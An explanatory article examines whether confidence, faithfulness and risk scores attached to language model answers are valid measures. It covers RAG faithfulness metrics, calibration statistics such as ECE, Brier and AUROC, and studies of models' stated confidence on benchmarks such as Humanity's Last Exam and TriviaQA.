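# Do the confidence, faithfulness and risk scores attached to language model answers measure what they claim?

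## What do these scores claim to measure, and how can the claim be tested?

Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies often use them to answer questions about their own documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search step finds passages that look relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input.

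Many language model systems store scores beside each answer. A confidence score is meant to measure how likely the answer is to be correct, and a faithfulness score how closely it keeps to the source passages. A risk rating is meant to measure how dangerous the answer, or an action the model proposes, would be. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a system and to decide which answers a person should review. Some scores come from the model itself and others from a short program that counts something, but they look alike in a database, so a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell where they came from.

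Take an invented record from a help tool for building maintenance staff.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the relief valve on a Model K need testing? |
| Retrieved passage | Model K boilers: test the relief valve every 12 months and record the result. |
| Answer | Test the boiler relief valve every 12 months. |
| Confidence | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.88 |
| Risk | low |

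Suppose the model that wrote the answer also produced the 0.92, when a second prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct. This is stated confidence, a number or phrase that a model generates to express how likely its answer is to be correct. The record would look the same if the field held token confidence, which a program computes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. A tester can check the answer against the manufacturer's current instruction for the valve, but one answer can't show whether the score is accurate, because answers scored 0.92 should be wrong about eight times in a hundred. The tester has to collect many answers with confidence near 0.92, check each against a verified reference and count how many are correct. If only 70% are correct, the confidence is too high.

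A program calculated the 0.88 by counting words. Seven of the answer's eight words occur in the passage, which gives 0.875. The missing word is "boiler", because the passage has "boilers". An independent check is to have a careful reader compare the claims in the answer with those in the passage. That reader would find the answer fully supported, even though its score is below 1.

The word "low" is harder to test than either number. The model picked it from a list of terms that nobody defined. It could mean that harm is improbable, that any harm would be mild, or that the answer breaks no content rule. Until someone specifies which harm counts, to whom and over what period, no fact could show "low" to be wrong. Once that is defined, the rating could be checked against incident records. A tester could also run a proposed action in a closed test environment and look at the result. *Validity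 Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies methods from survey economics to language models, frames one such test as a comparison between a model's statements and its actions.

### Four separate targets

Confidence, faithfulness and risk scores relate to four properties of an answer. Correctness is whether the answer is true or matches a verified reference answer. Source faithfulness is whether the source text supports everything the answer asserts, even if the assertions are false. Use of the source is whether the model drew the answer from that text rather than from its training data. Possible harm is the damage that could result if someone acts on the answer.

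An answer can be faithful to its source passage and still be false. Suppose the manufacturer has shortened the test interval from 12 months to six, and the search index still holds the old manual. The answer "every 12 months" is then wrong, but the passage fully supports it, so a perfect faithfulness check would correctly give it 1.0.

An answer can also be true but unfaithful. Given the same old manual, a model whose training data included the revision notice might answer "every six months", which is correct but contradicted by the passage. IBM's *Evaluation*, a documentation page for the RAG-tuning package ai4rag, gives a milder example. The question is about the capital of France, the retrieved text only places France in Western Europe, and the answer is Paris. The page correctly marks this as low faithfulness.

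*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a usable test of whether a source supports a statement. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would be willing to affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The reader first uses the context to fill in what the statement means, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes a full sentence about George Harrison and the release of his first solo album. The Google team deliberately excluded the truth of s from the test and left the quality of the source to other measures.

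A statement can pass that test without appearing word for word in the source. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The source doesn't contain the figure 558. To accept it, a reader has to add the three times, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. The human check used as the standard for source faithfulness therefore depends partly on background knowledge, and annotators will sometimes disagree about how much of it to allow. With training, their annotators reached moderate to high agreement.

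In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark unsupported material in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Over 90% of the material that the summarizers had brought in from outside the article was wrong. The paper calls the correct additions "factual hallucination". In one example, a summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016 when the article gives no year. An unfaithful addition was therefore a good sign of a false one in these 2020 systems, but the link should weaken as models come to know more. Maynez and colleagues also argued that true additions are acceptable if they make a better summary, though they reported that researchers disagreed on this. The answer may depend on how the summary is used, since a compliance team would have to remove background that a sports desk might welcome.

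Of the things these scores claim to measure, readers most easily overlook whether the model used its source, because the finished answer may not show it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model might take the answer from the document, or it might produce "Berlin" from training and then cite the document because the two agree. The output is identical in both cases. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

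Testing whether a passage causally influenced an answer requires an experiment. In the boiler case, a tester could change "12 months" in the passage to "9 months" and ask again. If the answer becomes nine months, the model relied on the passage on that occasion. If it stays at twelve, the model more likely got the yearly interval from elsewhere, but this is not proof. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model that did use a document may fall back on other evidence or on memory once the document changes. Their other test adds irrelevant documents to the input. If the answer stays the same, the citations should too, but in their trial of a commercial model the citations often changed.

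How harmful an answer is varies separately from how accurate or well sourced it is. For example, accurate, well-sourced instructions for disabling a relief valve are more dangerous than a false statement about the colour of the valve's handle.

### What a high faithfulness score cannot establish

Commercial documentation already conflates two of these targets. AutoRAG, from the software company Red Hat, tests many combinations of retrieval and generation settings on a customer's documents and ranks them on a leaderboard. Red Hat's *AutoRAG overview* labels the feature a Technology Preview and advises against production use. One of AutoRAG's three metrics is answer faithfulness, scored from 0 to 1. *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* states that a high score means the information in the answer comes from the retrieved documents, "not from the model's training data".

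That is a claim about where the answer came from, which a measure of support cannot establish. When the documents and the training data contain the same fact, as they do for Berlin, an answer gets the highest support score whichever one the model used. To find out which it used, a tester has to change or withhold the documents and see how the answer responds.

Red Hat's reading will still often be true. Customers point AutoRAG at their own manuals and policies, and a model that never saw those texts in training can hardly have recited them from memory. If the documents support an answer, that is then decent evidence that the model used them. But this inference depends on the documents being private, which the score does not measure, and it fails when the collection consists of public regulations or product manuals from the open web. The same page recommends optimizing for faithfulness where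 traceability to sources is critical, such as in compliance and legal work, but a model is likely to have seen statutes and published rules in training.

Red Hat also interprets combinations of scores. It takes high correctness with low faithfulness as a sign that the model draws on training data. This inference is sounder, since a correct fact that is missing from the passages must have come from somewhere else, but a low faithfulness score may only mean that the metric failed to recognize a paraphrase. Red Hat takes high faithfulness with low correctness to mean that the retrieved text lacks the most accurate answer. IBM offers another possible explanation for this pattern, which is that the reference answers in the test set are too specific.

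The page on AutoRAG's metrics gives no formula for the score. Red Hat's *ai4rag package update request*, an entry in the company's issue tracker, is a request for IBM's ai4rag package for the new AutoRAG feature, and ai4rag takes its metrics from the unitxt library. IBM's own AutoAI product has a metric with the same name. IBM's *Automating a RAG pattern with AutoAI* lists it under unitxt's "lexical" metrics, and IBM's *Customizing RAG experiment settings* describes it as a count of the answer tokens that occur in the retrieved text. AutoRAG's score is probably the same kind of count, but these documents do not prove it. The objection applies either way, because even a perfect judge of whether the passage supports the answer would see only the passage and the answer.

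### Proxies, reliability and validity

Social scientists have long dealt with this kind of gap, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their tools to computer science. These tools start with the construct, a quantity of interest that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions. The simplest method is to use a proxy, something easy to compute that stands in for the construct. Income, for example, is a proxy for socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings.

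In one of their cases, American health systems used an untested proxy to pick patients for extra care. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs, but the software they used predicted care costs. Costs depend on how easily a patient can get care as well as on need, and Black patients had very different costs from white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The software may have predicted costs well, but it was a mistake to treat those costs as a measure of need.

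All three fields of the boiler record are proxies in this sense. The record uses a word count to represent support by the source, a number the model generates to represent the probability of being right, and a word chosen from a fixed list to represent danger.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when only irrelevant details of the measurement change. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced, respected New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Reliability is easy to check with language models, as *Validity Without Ground Truth* points out, because a tester can run the same model as often as necessary. The check must also cover whether results hold up when the vendor replaces the model with a new version, which human testing does not have to do.

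Stated confidence can fail this check badly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five open Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways. One prompt asked for an integer from 0 to 100. Another offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If all three measure the same confidence, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. The team set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

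This is partly because about 87% of the integers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything. More tellingly, the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. Under that scoring, answering with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. These are small models, with at most seven billion parameters, and the figures may not carry over to the large commercial models of late 2026. But they do show that a stored confidence score of 0.92 means little without the prompt that produced it.

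A score can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. The word counter gives the boiler answer 0.88 every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as graders, explains that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree. The case for a score's validity draws on several kinds of evidence and applies to a particular use.

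Part of that evidence concerns content, meaning whether the score covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to rate defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and omits crimes that led to no arrest. In the boiler record, the risk field has the biggest content problem, because nobody specified what it covers. Confidence has a content problem too when answers are longer. If an answer makes five claims, a single 0.92 could apply to all five together or only to the main one.

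Agreement with other measures of the same construct is a second kind of evidence, but it is easy to misuse. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other risk tools that also count arrests, and that this agreement would hide their shared flaw. Two word-counting metrics will agree for the same reason. Pooling results across models and tasks can also mislead. In the Qwen2.5 data, the raw stated confidence and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) correlated at only 0.09. After Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both separately for each combination of model and task, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of that rise to some combinations being harder than others, which both signals now reflected. A score should also not track things unrelated to the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*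 (2026) treats these two requirements together as the core of validity. A confidence score that rose with the length of an answer while accuracy did not would fail the second.

A valid score should also predict outcomes that were not used to compute it. For confidence the outcome is correctness, and for a risk rating it is incidents or observed behaviour. The care-cost case suggests checking subgroups as well. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, so the same score corresponded to different levels of health. Similarly, answers given with a confidence of 0.92 might be 95% accurate for questions in English and 75% accurate for questions in Swahili, and an overall average would hide the difference.

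Finally, Jacobs and Wallach hold that a score's validity depends partly on the consequences of using it. Schools whose funding and staffing depended on test-based ratings began to teach to the test. Similarly, a RAG developer who tunes a system to maximize a word count may choose the configuration that copies most.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence has the best-developed statistics of the three scores because it is a probability that can be checked against whether the answer is right. Two properties matter, calibration and discrimination, and they are easy to confuse. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers marked 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

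The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *N* answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

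$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. It responds to both calibration and discrimination, and a formula that Allan Murphy published for weather forecasts in 1973 separates them. Group the answers by confidence, and let $n_k$ be the number of answers in group *k*, $p_k$ their confidence, $\bar{y}_k$ their accuracy and $\bar{y}$ the accuracy overall. Then

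$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Forecasters use "reliability" to mean calibration error, not the stability of a measurement, so lower is better. Resolution grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of answers that are right, so the confidence scores don't affect it.

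The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets that you win. A tie counts as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

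Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.8 every time. Model B gives 0.9 on its right answers and 0.7 on its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.106 |
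| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0 | 0.106 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Model A's answers form one group, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so its ECE is zero. All 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied on confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, all of which comes from the uncertainty term. Model B has a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.1 on 80 answers and 0.7 on the other 20, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.106.

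Model A has a perfect ECE and Model B has a poor one, yet Model A's score is useless for deciding which answers to check. Because the score is the same for every answer, any cutoff lets through all 100 or none, and changing the number wouldn't help. The score adds nothing to knowing that the model is right 80% of the time. With Model B, a cutoff at 0.8 sends exactly the 20 wrong answers to a reviewer. A tester who has seen the outcomes can also make Model B's scores perfect by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0.

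Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all of Model B's answers are put into one wide bin, their average confidence is 0.86 and their accuracy is 0.80, so ECE falls from 0.22 to 0.06 even though the confidences are unchanged. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins to be chosen.

Real models come close to Model A. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 test questions, of which the Qwen2.5 models got 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, lower than the 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. But agreement had higher resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average: in nine of the ten combinations of model and task,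 it never went above 0.5. It still carried some information, since a constant 0.28 would have had a Brier score of 0.202 on the same questions, though some of that advantage may only reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

Recalibration can create the same appearance. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw output scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), the fitted constants were mostly between 5 and 10, large enough to lower confidence on every question and bring the average close to the actual accuracy. This reduced ECE, but AUROC remained unsatisfactory.

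AUROC, by contrast, measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged, so a model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.98 to its wrong ones also scores 1.0. For this reason, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers ranking less useful than calibration in deployment. That holds when someone reads the number as a probability, for instance to weigh the possible harm from a wrong answer. When people use the score only to choose which answers to review first, ranking is what matters, and Model B is the better choice.

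The Brier score covers both properties, but it is hard to compare between test sets because it depends on the share of answers that are right. A forecast that always states the average accuracy as its confidence scores 0.25 when half the answers are right, 0.16 when 80% are, and 0.09 when 90% are. A vendor can therefore report a lower, and so better, Brier score by choosing easier questions, without improving the confidence scores.

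## How well does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Early papers set out most of the positions that later work has tested. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) asked a model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the token "true". This probability, usually written P(True), could sometimes distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin et al., 2022) trained a model to write out a probability, which matched its accuracy well. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that models trained for chat could state their confidence when asked, and that this stated confidence was better calibrated than their token confidence.

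According to Cacioli (2026) in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100% and were too high. Later tests have not always confirmed Tian's ranking. On American medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token confidence had better Brier scores than stated confidence in every model.

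### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. The prompt asks a model for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. Scale then computes a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps, so that large ones count for more:

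$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* shows calibration errors from 34 to 89 on a scale of 100, and its most accurate model got 25% of the questions right. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, which has a notice from September 2026, the top-ranked model has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. The lowest error is 20, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. Wikipedia's article on the exam lists some of Scale's figures by model as of May 2026: errors of 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, with accuracies between 36% and 46%.

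The best models still have large calibration errors, and these errors can fall without the models getting any better at judging their own answers. A model that always stated 93% confidence would have an error of 85 if it got 8% of the questions right and 38 if it got 55% right. The model with an error of 20 must be stating lower confidence, since its average can't be far above 67%. But assigning 50% confidence to every one of that model's answers would produce an error of about 4.

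In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on four OpenAI models. They replaced each stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
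| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

Three of the models did worse than random numbers, and o3's two-point lead was not statistically significant. o3's confidence scores were spread almost evenly over the scale, but its answers were not clearly more accurate where its confidence was higher. In every row, the calibration error is close to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On a test this hard, the published calibration error is therefore little help in judging whether a model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

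The way the organizers selected questions also adds some overconfidence to the results. They considered an exact-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong. Suppose a calibrated model is right on 90% of the questions where it states 90% confidence. If the organizers keep only the questions it got wrong, it will score zero on them despite stating 90% confidence on many. Newer models were not used in the selection, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as the models that were.

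*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that HLE's main score gives no credit for "I don't know", and that the calibration error covers only the probability a model states after answering. A model could learn to state low probabilities and still guess at every question.

Some of the measured overconfidence comes from mistakes in the test. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. On the text questions where the team had changed the wording or the reference answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and its calibration error fell from 59 to 27.

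The error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as would happen if the models stated roughly the same confidence both times and only the marking changed. The new wording may also have made some questions easier. The team used answers from leading models to help find faulty questions, which could favour corrections that agree with the models. On the full set of text questions, the error fell less, from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the known mistakes account for a minority of the overconfidence on HLE.

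### Hard questions and easy ones

A test made up of hard questions can't show whether models are overconfident in general. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across all the sets, the models' average stated confidence in their preferred answer was 88%, and they got 79% right.

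That average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether answers the researchers supplied were true. All but the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on the science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. OpenAI's o3 shows it too. It stated 55% confidence on HLE, where it got 20% right, but Han and colleagues found that it stated 84% confidence on school-level maths problems and got 97% right.

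Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a task called LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty and keep the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability:

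$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here *k* is the guess, *r* the margin in years, *a* the age already reached and *s* the sex. $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that a person of age *a* and sex *s* lives to age *i*, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance of dying at age *i* after reaching it. LifeEval therefore has a known probability for every answer, so a tester can check each stated confidence separately.

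With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability of a correct answer was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the actual probability did.

Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation that psychologists had already proposed for people. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. A simple model shows why this alone produces the effect. Let *p* be the chance of being right on a question and $\bar{p}$ its average over the test. Suppose that stated confidence *c* has the average $\bar{c}$ and moves by only a fraction *b* of any change in *p*, so that $c = \bar{c} + b(p - \bar{p})$. Then

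$$c - p = \underbrace{(\bar{c} - \bar{p})}_{\text{average overconfidence}} + \underbrace{(1-b)(\bar{p} - p)}_{\text{hard-easy effect}}$$

A model with $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{p}$ both at 0.8 has no overconfidence on average. If *b* is 0.5, it states 60% confidence on questions it has a 40% chance of getting right, and so looks badly overconfident. On questions it has a 95% chance of getting right, it states 87.5% and looks underconfident. In LifeEval, the actual probability rose by 82 points from the narrowest margin to the widest while stated confidence rose by 46, so *b* was about 0.56.

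Any single figure for overconfidence, including the nine points in this study, therefore depends on how hard the questions were. But noise doesn't explain everything. On LifeEval, the six models that Michael and colleagues class as chat models stated an average confidence of 66.5% when the actual probability was 52.8%, so they were also too confident overall.

Models also differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the chat models. The team also measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, using a slope that would be 0 if a model's confidence adjusted fully and about 1 if it didn't adjust at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence was about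 the same whatever the margin. Reasoning may not be why the reasoning models did better, since they were also among the stronger models in the study. The life tables are public, and some models may have learned them in training.

There is some evidence that models adjust their confidence less than people do. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared how people and ChatGPT estimated their total scores before and after a quiz. People expected to get 18.0 questions right, got 15.5 right and afterwards estimated 16.7. ChatGPT expected 22.7, got 16.3 right and afterwards estimated 22.9.

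### Opposite results on trivia

The hard-easy effect concerns calibration. On discrimination, two studies from 2026 disagree sharply, although both took their questions from the same collection, TriviaQA.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions. Each model gave its answer and its confidence together. Of the 99 questions the team kept, DeepSeek answered 90 correctly and Sonnet 91. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and its ECE was below 0.05 for both.

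These are very good scores, but they are based on nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet. One more mistake, stated with more confidence than any right answer, would have lowered DeepSeek's AUROC to 0.86.

The team compared this confidence with three alternatives. For the first, they used a second prompt to ask each model for the probability that its answer was true. For the second, they had each model answer the question three more times and calculated an agreement score, the share of new answers that matched the original. The third was the average of stated confidence and the agreement score.

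| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement did worst because a model that has learned something false tends to repeat it. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake. In the small Qwen2.5 models, however, Ghosh and colleagues found agreement more informative than stated confidence. They used ten samples, while Meyer and colleagues used three, which allow only four possible scores. A stronger model may also make fewer random errors, so that more of its errors are ones it repeats consistently. Averaging agreement and stated confidence brought no reliable gain.

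Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the wording of the request affects the scores. They kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence in two new ways, once as a probability of being right and once as a probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The scores differed from those given by the original follow-up prompt by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. A system that sent every answer below 0.8 to a reviewer would therefore have sent a somewhat different set for each wording. This is a failure of reliability, though a much milder one than Ghosh and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5.

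Wrong labels affected the results here, as they did on HLE. Automatic marking initially put accuracy at 86% for DeepSeek and 88% for Sonnet. The team checked each answer marked wrong and found that the program had rejected some correct ones because of the form of a name. In another case, the reference answer for the number of Grand Slam titles won by the tennis player Jimmy Connors was ten, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The team corrected four of DeepSeek's marks and three of Sonnet's, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. These changes removed five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors.

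A correct, high-confidence answer mislabeled as wrong looks like overconfidence, so a handful of bad labels can distort a test with so few errors. However, the team checked only the answers marked wrong, so any false answer the program had accepted still counted as correct, which may make both models look better than they are.

A smaller trial used longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about people's lives, each with its own confidence score, and the team had them checked against Wikipedia. Average confidence was 0.92 for the 83 supported claims and 0.83 for the five contradicted ones, a score that a reader is unlikely to take as a warning.

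The results for small models were far worse. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 TriviaQA questions to seven open models with three to nine billion parameters and asked for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the confidences were 95 or higher, a share Cacioli calls the ceiling rate. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

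Cacioli also put each model through a validity screen adapted from clinical personality tests. Psychologists check such a test for response patterns that would make it meaningless, such as agreeing with every item, before they interpret it. The screen for models divides answers into high confidence (0.5 or more) and low confidence (below 0.5) and applies the following checks.

| What the check looks for | How the screen computes it | Invalid if |
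|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant confidence | Number of distinct values, and share of answers on one side of 0.5 | Fewer than three values, or more than 95% on one side |
| High confidence in errors (*L*) | Share of wrong answers with high confidence | 0.95 or more |
| Low confidence in right answers ($F_p$) | Share of right answers with low confidence | 0.50 or more |
| Reversed confidence (*RBS*) | $F_p - (1 - L)$ | Above 0.05 |

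The last three checks also require a confidence interval that supports the verdict. If any of the four groups (right or wrong, with high or low confidence) has fewer than five answers, the screen returns "insufficient" unless it has already found the confidence to be nearly constant. The screen classed all seven models as invalid because more than 95% of their confidences were on one side of 0.5. Two of them never gave a confidence below 0.5 in more than 500 answers.

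The verdict "invalid" is too harsh, because the screen ignores differences between confidence scores above 0.5. Model B in the earlier example, which gave 0.9 to its right answers and 0.7 to its wrong ones, would fail even though its confidence separates them perfectly. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 could not pass on the data from Meyer and colleagues either, because the screen needs at least five wrong answers at high confidence and five at low confidence, and each model had only eight or nine in total.

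The ceiling rate is stronger evidence against the small models than the screen's verdict. Between 24% and 41% of their answers were wrong, yet nearly all their answers had a confidence close to 100, so no confidence cutoff can find most of the errors. The scores did contain some information about difficulty, since the seven models' average confidence on a question had a correlation of 0.50 with how hard it was. Cacioli also tried a scale of ten verbal labels, but the new prompt disrupted the models' answers, and five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy.

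Larger models can fail this kind of screen too. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli had 20 models decide after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The screen classified four as invalid, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew right answers far more often than wrong ones. The other 16 mostly kept the right answers, but the average correlation between keeping an answer and being right was only 0.18.

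### Confidence in the model's own answers

A stored confidence score usually rates an answer that the same model has just written, and this seems to raise the score. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They placed each of the four options either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. A model that judged only the content of an option would have given it the same confidence in either message.

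The six open models gave an option higher confidence when it was presented as their own rather than the user's, by an average of 18 points for percentages and 27 points for verbal labels converted to numbers. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. ECE also rose in both cases. Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the team asked, the average total was between 135% and 243% for options presented as the user's, and between 198% and 315% for options presented as the model's own.

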